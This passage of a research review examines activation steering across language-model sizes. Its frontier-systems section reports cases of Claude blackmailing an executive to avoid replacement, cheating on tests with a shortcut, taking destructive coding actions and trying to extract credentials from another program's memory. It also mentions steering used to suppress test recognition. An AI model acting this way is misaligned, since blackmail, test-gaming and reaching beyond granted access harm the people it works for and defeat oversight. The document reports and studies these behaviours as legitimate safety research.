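These studies disagree partly because they measure strength in different ways. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, examined how much such choices matter in 17 models of 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. For each concept, they made a contrastive vector from a few sentences about it and some neutral ones. They then added the vector while the model processed neutral prompts, such as "My favourite … is", and checked whether the model favoured words related to the concept.

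The first experiments used common default choices: each vector was added at a fixed layer, at its original length multiplied by the same number in every model, and the effect was measured on the probability of the target word's first token. Across five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, this effect rose steadily with size, so steerability seemed to emerge as models grew.

The same multiplier produces a different push in each model. Across the five models, the original vector was between 12% and 27% as long as the residual stream, with no clear relation to model size. Wu and colleagues therefore set the steering strength as a fraction of the stream's length.

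They also adopted a stricter measure of success. It is how much a vector raises the log-probability of words about Paris relative to words about Tokyo. The probability of "Paris" alone can rise because the vector makes the model favour cities in general, or because it makes unlikely words more likely. A concept passes the test only if its own vector raises this difference, the other concept's vector lowers it, and random vectors do neither.

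Finally, Wu and colleagues used some of the 24 concepts to choose the best layer and strength for each model, and tested that choice on the rest. The share of concepts that passed was 0.71, 1.00, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.75, from the smallest model to the largest. When they had steered every model at a layer two thirds of the way through and a strength of 1, the shares were 0.50, 0.88, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, which could make it seem that steering breaks down in larger models. Steering worked best about 80% of the way through every model, so the original layer had been too early for all of them.

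With all three corrections, the steering effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to +0.73. Since the interval includes zero, the trend is not statistically significant.

Wu and colleagues say that the apparent rise came from combining raw units, the first-token measure and a fixed operating point, and that correcting any one of them removed it. They point out that nobody in the steering literature had claimed such a rise. They wanted to show how easily default settings can create one. The same settings could create a false decline, which is a reason to doubt the trend in Llama 2.

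However, "removed" is a little too strong. In a separate comparison, the researchers kept the stricter measure but used raw units and a fixed operating point. The slope was +0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.62 that barely includes zero. Also correcting the units and the operating point did not bring the slope closer to zero.

### Why the audit does not show that size is irrelevant

Even the reported interval is consistent with a moderate trend. Model size doubles about 4.5 times between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, so a slope of 0.73 per doubling would raise the effect by about 3.3, compared with an average effect of about 12 in these models. Wu and colleagues estimate that they would need three to four times as many concepts or models to rule out a rise of 0.3 per doubling.

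The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the interval comes from resampling the concepts while keeping the same five models, so it mostly reflects the choice of concepts. The average effects in the five models were 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1, and they differ between neighbouring sizes by far more than any plausible trend would produce. An ordinary regression on these five numbers gives almost the same slope, 0.30, but an interval from about −3.7 to +4.3. A slope at either end of that interval would mean a change larger than the average effect.

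The five models also come from separate training runs, so they may differ in more than size. The other families show how large such differences can be. This table gives the steering effect in all 17 models.

| Family | 0.6–2B | 3–4B | 8–9B | 14B | 24–32B | 70–72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 9.4 and 17.2 | 6.9 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Llama | 11.0 | 13.1 | 11.0 | – | – | 4.5 |
| Phi | – | 29.4 | – | 17.8 | – | – |
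| Mistral | – | – | 7.0 | – | 5.5 | – |
| Gemma | – | – | 21.0 | – | 22.9 | – |

Among models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, steering has three times as large an effect on Gemma as on Mistral's model. This difference between families is as large as almost any difference between sizes within a family.

Steering has an effect clearly above zero in every model with at least 24 billion parameters, but the effect is smaller in the largest Qwen and Llama models than in most smaller models in the same family. This might be a real decline, but Wu and colleagues tried fewer layers and strengths on the large models, so they were more likely to have missed the best setting. They also ran the large models at reduced numerical precision, which probably matters little because the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model showed similar effects (4.9 and 4.3) at the two precisions they tried.

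The audit provides little evidence on whether more behaviours respond to steering in larger models. Its concepts include Paris, Einstein, pianos and dolphins, which even the smallest model very likely represents. Researchers would need to include concepts that small models lack to answer this question.

### Other ways to make the push equal

Researchers now commonly measure steering strength relative to the residual stream. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does this separately at each token, so larger activations get a larger push. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) instead measures the relative change after steering, and finds that many effective settings change the stream only modestly, while large changes more often make the text break down.

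But equally long steering vectors don't necessarily have equally strong effects, as Wu and colleagues note. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a vision-language model with emotion vectors, gives a reason. In the three layers it uses, the residual stream has an average length of 244 to 391, while the differences between emotional and neutral examples are only 33 to 59 long. A vector as long as the stream would be about seven times as long as these differences, so the study measures strength relative to them instead.

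A third option is to equalize the damage steering does. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) adjusts each vector until the model's average loss on text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rises by 0.5. A fourth option is to tune the steering strength until the activations reach the same average score for the concept. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) does this for seven models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, then compares how much general performance suffers.

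These measures can rank models differently. Suppose a large model responds half as much as a small one to an added vector of the same relative length, but its text degrades only a quarter as much. The large model seems harder to steer when the two are compared at equal relative length, but may seem easier when they are compared at equal damage to the text. Comparing at equal damage is better for judging whether steering is practical, while comparing at equal relative length is more informative about how models process an added vector.

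Whichever measure researchers use, they also need to check that the vector's direction matters. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares a function vector for a target task with other vectors of the same length. In a Llama model, the target vector had an effect of 0.82, while the four comparison vectors ranged from −0.32 to 0.09. In a Qwen model, the target vector's effect was 0.54, but three of the comparison vectors scored between 0.61 and 0.67. Without those comparisons, the two models would have seemed to respond similarly to the target vector.

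### What steering costs

Steering can produce the intended behaviour but damage the model's other abilities. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Mind the Performance Gap*, using Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. They steered the models with Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that takes a written description of a behaviour and selects sparse autoencoder features to produce it. They tried 14 styles, such as humorous, concise or motivational, on 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. A judge model scored each answer for the intended behaviour and for coherence.

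| | 8B, unsteered | 8B, steered | 70B, unsteered | 70B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour score | 2.78 | 3.34 | 3.09 | 3.57 |
| Coherence score | 4.57 | 2.24 | 4.95 | 3.89 |
| MMLU accuracy | 64.1% | 46.3% | 85.5% | 73.4% |

Steering increased the intended behaviour by about the same amount in both models, but the larger one lost less accuracy and much less coherence. Random guessing would get 25% of these questions right. Steering removed almost half of the smaller model's accuracy above that level and a fifth of the larger model's.

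In Gemma, by contrast, the larger models broke down sooner. The tasks may explain the difference, since adopting a style does not require a model to contradict facts it has learned. The study also found exceptions, such as the 70-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy fell to 36.3% when steered to be motivational. The comparison between the two Llama models is only suggestive, because they come from different versions of Llama and the researchers did not match the steering strength.

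In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) limits in advance how much accuracy a model may lose, then measures how far steering can change its behaviour within that limit. Raj used contrastive vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and hallucination, in four chat models. For each behaviour and direction, Raj chose the best layer, then the strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering accuracy on any of three benchmarks by more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. To allow for chance, the lower end of the confidence interval also had to stay within the limit. Raj then tested the chosen setting, unchanged, on new questions.

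| Largest loss allowed | Cases where some steering fitted the limit | Settings that passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |

With the 1-point limit, only 9 of the 56 cases gave a usable setting. In 32 cases, no amount of steering was acceptable. Of the settings chosen in the other 24, 23 still changed the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 kept the loss within a point.

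The 1-point result is partly statistical, as Raj acknowledges. If steering changes 6% of the answers on a benchmark of 1,500 questions, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong, accuracy stays the same. But the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in accuracy is more than a point below zero, so the setting fails.

The limits also prevent large losses only in the skills they cover. At the settings chosen under the 3-point limit, accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell by 10.2 points on average, although the drop was clear in only 14 of the 56 cases. The models also became worse at predicting ordinary text, and this decline correlated strongly (0.82) with the length of the steering vector relative to the residual stream. This is some evidence that relative length measures part of steering's effect on a model.

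All four of Raj's models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results can't show a trend with size, but they do show how much models of similar size can differ. Under the 3-point limit, 12 of 14 settings passed in Qwen2.5 and 8 of 14 in Mistral. Steering worked best about two thirds of the way through the layers in Qwen2.5, and between roughly a third and halfway in the other three models.

Another reason for caution about Llama 2's refusals is that Ali and colleagues measured them with multiple-choice questions, and a trend in those answers may not carry over to what the models write. When Raj's models wrote their own answers, steering away from refusal lowered the average refusal score from 2.62 to 2.25, but steering towards refusal did not raise it (2.51).

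### Accuracy gains at 30 and 70 billion parameters

Steering can also raise accuracy in larger models. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) select at most 100 numbers in a model's activations that tend to differ between right and wrong answers, and scale them up or down. The change depends on the input, unlike with a fixed steering vector. They report modest gains on tasks with two possible answers: BoolQ, WinoGrande and COPA, in which the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event.

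The table gives accuracy in percent before and after steering, with the share of errors that steering removed in brackets.

| Model | BoolQ | COPA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 70.5 to 75.6 (17%) | 70.8 to 82.8 (41%) | 50.9 to 53.3 (5%) |
| Gemma-2-27B | 86.9 to 88.4 (12%) | 86.0 to 89.8 (27%) | 63.6 to 66.3 (7%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 86.8 to 88.7 (14%) | 93.4 to 97.8 (67%) | 66.0 to 67.2 (3%) |
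| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.5 to 90.7 (11%) | 98.6 to 99.2 (43%) | 78.1 to 80.0 (8%) |

Steering improves accuracy on BoolQ and COPA by far fewer percentage points in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion-parameter one. But the larger model makes far fewer errors without steering, and the improvement as a share of those errors does not decline steadily with size.

The gains at the top of the scale are also hard to distinguish from chance. COPA has 500 test questions, so an increase from 98.6% to 99.2% means only three more correct answers, and the settings were tuned for each task. The Qwen model's size is ambiguous because it has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token.

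None of this helps to decide whether steering adds an ability, because the answers are so easy to guess.

### What stays the same across sizes

Model size seems to change how strongly concepts respond to steering more than it changes their ranking. Billa's accessibility scores from Qwen2.5-1.5B predicted which concepts would steer well in Llama-3.1-8B, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Llama's own scores did only slightly better, at 0.91. Some of this agreement comes from concepts that score close to zero and hardly respond in any model. Even so, researchers could use a small model to choose concepts worth testing in a large one.

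Properties of the examples probably explain part of this stability. Braun found that steering one Llama model tended to work better when the model separated the examples cleanly, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) finds the same link across model families. If the examples for a concept are clear, several models are likely to separate them.

Comparisons between models are most informative when they stay within one family, measure changes in log-odds, and use an operating point chosen separately for each model. The Qwen3 part of the audit comes closest to meeting these conditions. In it, familiar concepts respond to steering at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with no detectable trend as size increases.

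There is much less evidence about abilities that small models lack, because most of these studies use behaviours that every model compared can already show. The experiments on steered reasoning use tasks hard enough for small models to fail. In some comparisons, steering closed a larger share of the gap in larger models, and in others it closed a smaller share.

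## Steering in frontier systems

Only the developer of a closed model such as Claude, or someone the developer gives access to, can steer it. Outsiders therefore depend on what developers publish about steering these frontier models. Anthropic has published steering results in research papers and in system cards, which describe its tests of new models.

The best-known early case is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, from 2024, and that model is now several generations old. Steering with the feature made the model claim to be the bridge, but a chat model can also pretend to be a bridge if a user asks it to, so this case provides little evidence about the limits of steering.

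Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on the same models. In *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, the blogger jyhong notes that Anthropic has released neither the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.5 nor the code for its main steering study, and looks for similar vectors in Llama 3.1 8B instead. Finding them in Llama would support the method but couldn't confirm the numbers for Claude.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

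Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, made steering vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model at the time. They had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. They told Claude not to use the emotion's name or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey it through what the character did, thought and said.

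The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the residual stream for each emotion, starting from the 50th token of each story. They subtracted the average across emotions from each emotion's average, which gave one contrastive vector per emotion. They then took the directions that explained half of the variation in emotionally neutral text and removed them from the vectors.

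Very little information can have entered these vectors from outside, because the model wrote the stories and supplied the activations.

The representation reading clearly holds here, because the vectors respond to what a text means and not only to its wording. For instance, when a user mentions taking Tylenol for back pain, the "afraid" vector becomes more active as the stated dose rises to a dangerous level, although nothing else in the prompt changes. Sofroniew and colleagues found similar patterns of activity in the base model (correlations of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones), so the model had probably learned most of these concepts before Anthropic trained it to be an assistant.

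They then steered Claude in two situations where it sometimes misbehaves. In one, Claude plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. In the other, Claude has to write a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than Python allows. The tests happen to use evenly spaced numbers, so Claude can cheat by checking the first few numbers and applying a formula that passes the tests but gives wrong answers on other lists.

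The table shows how often Claude blackmailed the executive or cheated. The steering strength was 0.05 throughout.

| | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

The output reading also holds, because the unsteered model already blackmails and cheats fairly often. Steering raises the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, which multiplies the odds by about nine and adds 2.2 nats to the log-odds.

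In the same study, steering away from "desperate" at a strength of 0.1 produced a cheating rate of about 5% across seven impossible programming tasks, while steering towards it at the same strength produced a rate of about 70%. This fourteenfold difference compares two steered conditions and doesn't show how much steering raised cheating above the unsteered rate. On the list task, where we know the unsteered rate, steering slightly more than tripled cheating.

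For the blackmail test, Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version is too likely to identify the scenario as a possible test and never blackmails in it. Anthropic is more cautious in its own summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), writing that the released model rarely does so.

Steering the released version would have been a harder test of the amplification claim. If that version blackmailed once in 10,000 attempts, the same 2.2-nat push would raise the rate only to about 0.09%.

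### How the steered behaviour differs

Claude blackmails in a different manner when steered. Without steering, it usually expresses some ethical concern when it blackmails someone. Steering away from "nervous" made blackmail more common and mostly removed this concern, while steering away from "calm" produced frantic reasoning in capital letters. If steering only amplified existing behavior, the model would have kept its usual manner, although we'd expect an emotion vector to change the tone of its writing.

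With the "angry" vector, blackmail peaked at a steering strength of about 0.025. At 0.1, Claude often told the whole company about the affair instead, which gave up its leverage. Strong steering away from "calm" often had the same result. Claude also exposed the affair without steering, in some of the answers the researchers sampled to study the vectors' natural activity (50 for each of six versions of the prompt).

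The cheating is more informative about how the vector works. Multiplying the "desperate" vector by the output matrix gives high scores to words such as "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt". But Sofroniew and colleagues give an example of cheating under this vector in which the text shows no sign of desperation. Claude tries the honest solution, sees it fail, studies the tests and writes the shortcut. The vector's direct contribution to the logits can't easily explain this, so most of the effect probably comes from how later layers process the vector. A new ability would have to come from that later processing, but here steering produced a trick that Claude already used in 30% of unsteered attempts.

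Emotion vectors also changed which tasks Claude said it would prefer. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. They then added a vector, at a strength of 0.5, only at the tokens describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that Claude had chosen half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" one.

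Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering with an emotion's vector closely followed how strongly that vector's activity correlated with Claude's preferences before steering (r = 0.85). This is good evidence that the vectors act on something the model already uses when it chooses.

However, a vector rarely changes only one tendency. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more inclined to agree with users when it shouldn't. Steering away from them reduced this tendency but made Claude harsher. In one test, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future. The unsteered model politely suggested that it was a coincidence, while the model steered towards "loving" encouraged the belief.

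### Opposite effects in Mythos Preview

In Sonnet 4.5, adding a "calm" vector made blackmail and cheating rarer. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model that the company gave only to selected partners, reports that adding vectors for similar emotions made destructive actions more common during programming work. These actions include deleting files nobody asked the model to delete, overwriting a colleague's work and changing a live database in response to a simple question.

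The researchers collected real sessions from inside the company in which the model had taken destructive actions. They cut each transcript off just before the destructive action and had the model continue it with different steering vectors. They used vectors for emotions and personality traits, and features from a sparse autoencoder.

| Vector added | Deliberation before acting | Destructive actions |
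|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More |
| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Careful personalities, such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" | More | Fewer |

Anthropic suggests that positive emotions push the model to act immediately, while negative ones push it to stop and think, which makes the risks more apparent to it. The unsteered transcripts fit this explanation, since vectors for positive emotions were more active just before destructive actions than before the model paused to think in otherwise similar sessions.

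The results for the two models are compatible if the misbehaviour has different causes. Calm helps in the blackmail scenario because Claude faces a threat and reasons its way to a drastic response. In the programming sessions, a little worry helps because the model is carelessly removing an obstacle. The vector strengthens a similar concept in both cases, but its effect on behaviour depends on the situation.

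These experiments cannot show that steering created a behaviour, because every transcript came from a session where the model had already taken a destructive action without steering. The reported effects also compare adding a vector with subtracting it, so they do not measure how far either condition moved the model from its unsteered rate. The tests used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which took destructive actions more often than the final version.

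### When a stronger feature suppresses the action

Another experiment in the same system card shows why calling steering vectors "feature amplifiers" can be misleading. A user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. It searched the file system for them and eventually tried to extract them from another program's live memory.

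The researchers resampled this episode while steering with a sparse autoencoder feature for unsafe and risky code. Adding the feature strongly suppressed the search for credentials, often because the model declared the task unsafe and refused to continue. If steering simply turned up a behaviour, we would expect more searching. Subtracting the feature also suppressed the search, but in those runs the model never considered looking in memory and tried to do the job by ordinary means.

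In some other situations, steering moderately with such a feature made the forbidden action more likely, while steering more strongly made it less likely. The reversal came at strengths well below those that made the text incoherent. Anthropic thinks these features represent both an action and the fact that it is wrong, so weaker steering activates the idea of the action and stronger steering also triggers the model's tendency to refuse.

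The feature's directions weakly support this interpretation. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the risky-code feature all represent unpleasant, agitated emotions, but the highest cosine similarity is only 0.13.

So the vector may amplify a representation without amplifying the behaviour we associate with it. This is consistent with the output reading, since the model also refuses without steering. But it is another reason why a failed steering attempt does not show that a model lacks an ability. An experimenter who tried the feature only at a high strength might conclude that the model could not or would not hunt for credentials, even though it had done so without steering.

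Anthropic also steers models during safety tests to suppress internal signs that they recognise a test.

### A safeguard that would have weakened Fable 5

Steering can also hide an ability. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners. The two have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. One was meant to stop people from using the model to develop frontier language models, for example by designing specialised chips or building the systems that train such models.

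According to the original wording quoted by Simon Willison (2026), this safeguard would make Fable 5 less effective at such work by changing the prompt or by using steering vectors or a light form of fine-tuning. The user would not be told. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Researchers objected strongly, and Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours. In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company called the hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff". It had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one to learn what triggers it, so a visible one must be harder to evade and will block more harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models records the change on June 11. Flagged requests now go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user can see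 when this happens.

A vector that makes a model worse at something is not evidence against the amplification claim, because almost any vector will do that if it is strong enough. Weakening one ability without affecting the others is harder. Anthropic wrote that it expected little effect on the model beyond making it less useful for frontier development, but this was a prediction rather than a measured result.

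Results from smaller models give some reason for doubt, since Raj rarely found settings that kept the loss of accuracy within one percentage point. Anthropic's task would have been easier in one respect. A separate classifier would have applied the safeguard only to flagged requests, so the vector could have somewhat damaged other abilities without affecting most users. Steering was one of three methods that Anthropic named, so we can't tell from the plan how well it would have worked alone.

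### The score that steering would have to beat

The experiments on Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview measure how often a model does things it can already do. They do not test whether steering can raise a frontier model's score above the best it can reach without steering.

That best score can be very high. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored 94.1% on GPQA Diamond's science questions and 99.8% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, so a vector could hardly improve either result, whatever it added to the model. Harder tests leave more room for improvement. Mythos 5 scored 55.0% on RiemannBench, which contains 25 research-level math problems, and 28.6% on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems.

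The unsteered score also depends on how much work the model does. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure information online, one copy of Mythos 5 scored 88.0% with a limit of 10 million tokens. When several copies divided the work, the score rose to 93.3%. If a steering vector raised the single copy's score to 91%, that would not show that steering had added a new ability, because the same weights can already score higher without it.

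Whether steering adds a new ability is harder to establish in frontier systems than in small models, because frontier systems can think for longer, use tools and run in teams. An experimenter therefore has to search much harder for the best unsteered result before attributing a gain to the steering vector.

### How Llama-3.3-70B recovers from steering

Some large models correct themselves while a steering vector is still pushing them off course. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tested this in five open-weight chat models in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. The largest, Llama-3.3-70B, is much less capable than the frontier systems of 2026, but outside researchers can inspect and change its activations.

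Researchers asked the models 38 questions about how to do or understand something, such as how to calculate a probability. While a model answered, they steered it with a sparse autoencoder feature unrelated to the question. In one example, a feature for body positions made Llama-3.3-70B begin its explanation of probability with standing, sitting and lying down. The model then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better explanation, although the steering was still active and the answer included an irrelevant law of optics.

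To compare models fairly, the researchers adjusted the strength of each feature until the first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100. A judge model marked where an answer explicitly started again and scored each attempt. Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of about 4,900 steered answers and recovered in 3.8%, meaning its last attempt was better than its first. The other four models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, recovered in less than 1% of answers.

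The effect does not depend on sparse autoencoders. Contrastive vectors made from Wikipedia text gave a similar recovery rate of 3.6% in Llama-3.3-70B.

### A behaviour absent from the unsteered answers

None of 7,892 unsteered answers to these questions started over. Steering therefore seems at first to have produced a behaviour that the models did not show on their own, using vectors unrelated to correcting mistakes.

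A control experiment gives a simpler explanation. McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered Llama-3.3-70B the openings of steered answers that had gone off topic, as if it had written them itself. The model restarted its answer in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in the matching steered condition. About 95% of the unsteered restarts improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered ones.

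The model can therefore start again just from reading its own off-topic text, without detecting the vector. The vector makes recovery rarer and less successful. This also shows why the output reading has to include the words "or under some prompt", since the unsteered model had no reason to correct a good answer but readily corrected a bad one.

The model's behavior after the restart is harder to explain because the steering vector is still being applied. McKenzie and colleagues compared three steered conditions in 447 cases and scored the text for relevance to the question.

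| Text that the steered model continues from | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 8.7 |
| An on-topic passage by the unsteered model | 30.4 |
| Its own correction | 54.5 |

An on-topic passage helps the model stay on topic, but this accounts for only about half of the improvement after a correction. The model's own correction may be more useful context than an ordinary passage, or starting again may activate mechanisms that resist the vector. Case selection may also explain part of the difference, because McKenzie and colleagues count a recovery only if the later attempt scores higher. This would favour the third condition if the 447 cases met that definition.

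They also looked for the internal features involved in recovery and found 26 that responded differently to on-topic and off-topic answers. Setting these features to zero lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while doing the same to random features that were equally active did not lower it (4.2%). On 20 new questions, where the rate began at 5.0%, removing the 26 features reduced it by between 30% and 45%. These features therefore contribute to recovery, but most recoveries happen without them.

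A prompt had a much larger effect. When the researchers told Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track if it noticed it was off topic, it started over in 31.7% of answers and recovered in 14.8%. Without that instruction, it used only part of its ability to recover.

By contrast, when McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction, the model started again more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. The experiment tested only one training method and did not include steering during training, so it does not show that a small model cannot learn to recover.

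### Whether recovery depends on size

McKenzie and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of model size from the effects of design and training. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model recovered in less than 1% of answers, like the smallest models, so in their results one model stands out and recovery does not increase steadily with size.

The steering also entered the models at different depths, 41% of the way through Llama-3.3-70B and 59% of the way through Llama-3.1-8B. This left the large model 47 later layers in which to counteract the vector, compared with 13 in the small one. The judge also counted only explicit restarts as recovery, so a small model that drifted back to the question without explicitly restarting would not have counted.

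McKenzie and colleagues note that their finding is consistent with Ali and colleagues' result that steering refusals works less well in larger Llama 2 models. But recovery cannot directly cause that decline, because those models only chose between two labelled answers and could not change course partway through. Recovery better explains the results of the forum experiment on Gemma 3, where some larger models returned to the correct answer in the middle of a steered reply. At 3.8%, though, it is too rare to explain why a vector would fail most of the time.

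Models may also be able to detect steering more directly. McKenzie and colleagues cite Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) as evidence that models can sometimes detect an artificial change to their activations, and that this kind of ability increases with scale. If so, a frontier model could respond to being steered as well as to the concept in the vector, and an experimenter who saw an unusual answer would have to find out which had caused it.

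## How to test the claim across model sizes

No experiment so far has combined a skill the model certainly lacks, a thorough search of what the model can do unsteered, and a range of model sizes. If the model may already have the skill, any success from steering could be amplification. If the search isn't thorough, researchers can mistake an existing ability for a new one. A result at one size doesn't show whether the claim holds at others. Researchers could now run a test that meets all three conditions, mostly on public models.

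### Skills that a model lacks

The test should steer models towards skills they lack by construction, skills they learn late in training, and skills they already have. The last group serves as a check. If a vector can't bring out a skill that an ordinary prompt can, we can learn very little from its failure on a missing skill.

Researchers can produce a model that lacks a skill by filtering the relevant topic out of its training text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on web text with the medical content removed. The largest filtered models did about as well as guessing on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. An unfiltered model would need only 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as they did. This gap was narrower in smaller models, so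 an experimenter would have to measure how much of the skill is missing at each size.

Rathi and Radford got the figure of 7,000 by removing individual tokens. When they removed whole documents instead, it was about 30, probably because medical phrases remained in other documents. They recall that GPT-2 learned basic French from occasional phrases in English text.

At a larger size, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) released the 6.9-billion-parameter models that Barez and colleagues describe, some trained with text on biological hazards and some without it. The filtered models largely resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, though they could still use such information when a prompt supplied it. Public steering experiments should use a harmless topic, which requires training new models in the same way with that topic filtered out instead.

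A language model can have a skill even if its training text contains no examples of it. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained small models on chess games in which neither king was ever in check (under attack). When a check occurred in a new game, these models ranked the move actually played above all other legal replies 65% to 68% of the time, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on ordinary games.

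Another of their models learned to write molecules as strings of characters, but without any training on the digits that close a ring of atoms. It gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004. Two training steps after the researchers restored those digits, the probability was 0.36. If a steering vector had caused that jump, the model would have seemed to gain a new skill, although it had already learned most of what it needed from the rest of the text.

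Experimenters should report how much fine-tuning it takes to learn each missing skill, because a skill that takes little training to learn is a weak example of a missing one. For example, Marosi and Antal removed 97% of the documents about Rust, a programming language, from the training text of a 7-billion-parameter model. When they restored the documents, the model closed half of its deficit in predicting Rust terms with 2.1% of the training that an unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

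Models that have unlearned a skill are a poor substitute for models that never learned it. Chess models trained to forget how to answer a check recovered most of the skill within 12 steps of training on other positions, while models that had never learned it hardly changed.

### Models whose training text ends early

A model also lacks knowledge of events after its training text ends. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931, and a twin with the same design and training compute that was trained on modern web text. Both are available on talkie-lm's model page, *talkie 13b*. If a vector works in the twin and fails in the older-text model, it probably depends on knowledge that only the twin has.

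Programming is an especially useful test case. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text several example programs in Python and 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved a few problems, and larger ones did slightly better, but every correct answer was a single line or a small edit to an example. In one case, a model wrote a decoder for a cipher by changing a plus to a minus in the encoding program. If a steering vector made such a model write longer correct programs when examples and thousands of samples could not, that would be strong evidence against the performance reading.

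Some later text leaked into the training data even here, so the 13-billion-parameter model contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Experimenters should also use the base version, because the chat version was trained partly using modern Claude models.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built a 7-billion-parameter model with an earlier cutoff and compiled 2,344 historical events to test what such models know. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists two series of yearly models, TiMaGPT (2011 to 2022) and ChronoGPT (1999 to 2024). Researchers could steer one year's model towards the events of the next. They can use these families to test whether a vector adds knowledge to a particular model, but not how the answer changes with size, because the families also differ in training text and cutoff.

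An invented language avoids both problems. If researchers write its vocabulary and grammar after a model's training has ended, the model cannot have seen it, whatever the model's size.

### Steering an early checkpoint towards a later skill

With public checkpoints, researchers can steer a model towards a skill that it only learns later in training. Pythia is the best model family for this because, according to *Learning to Read Out* (2026), each model has 154 public checkpoints, and all sizes use the same tokenizer and the same order of training data.

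*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides suitable skills for this test. The study tracked 91 simple tasks during the training of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models learned the tasks in a similar order (average rank correlation 0.81), from copying text to multistep arithmetic. They mostly learned tasks that combine two skills after they had learned both skills. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" requires forming "running" and writing in capitals.

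This leaves a period of training in which a model has both ingredients but can't yet combine them. If a vector makes the model write "RUNNING" during that period, and the unsteered model almost never does, the output reading fails in the way that Turner and colleagues' example of eloquent mathematics suggests. A vector that worked before the model had either ingredient would be much more surprising and would also count against the representation reading.

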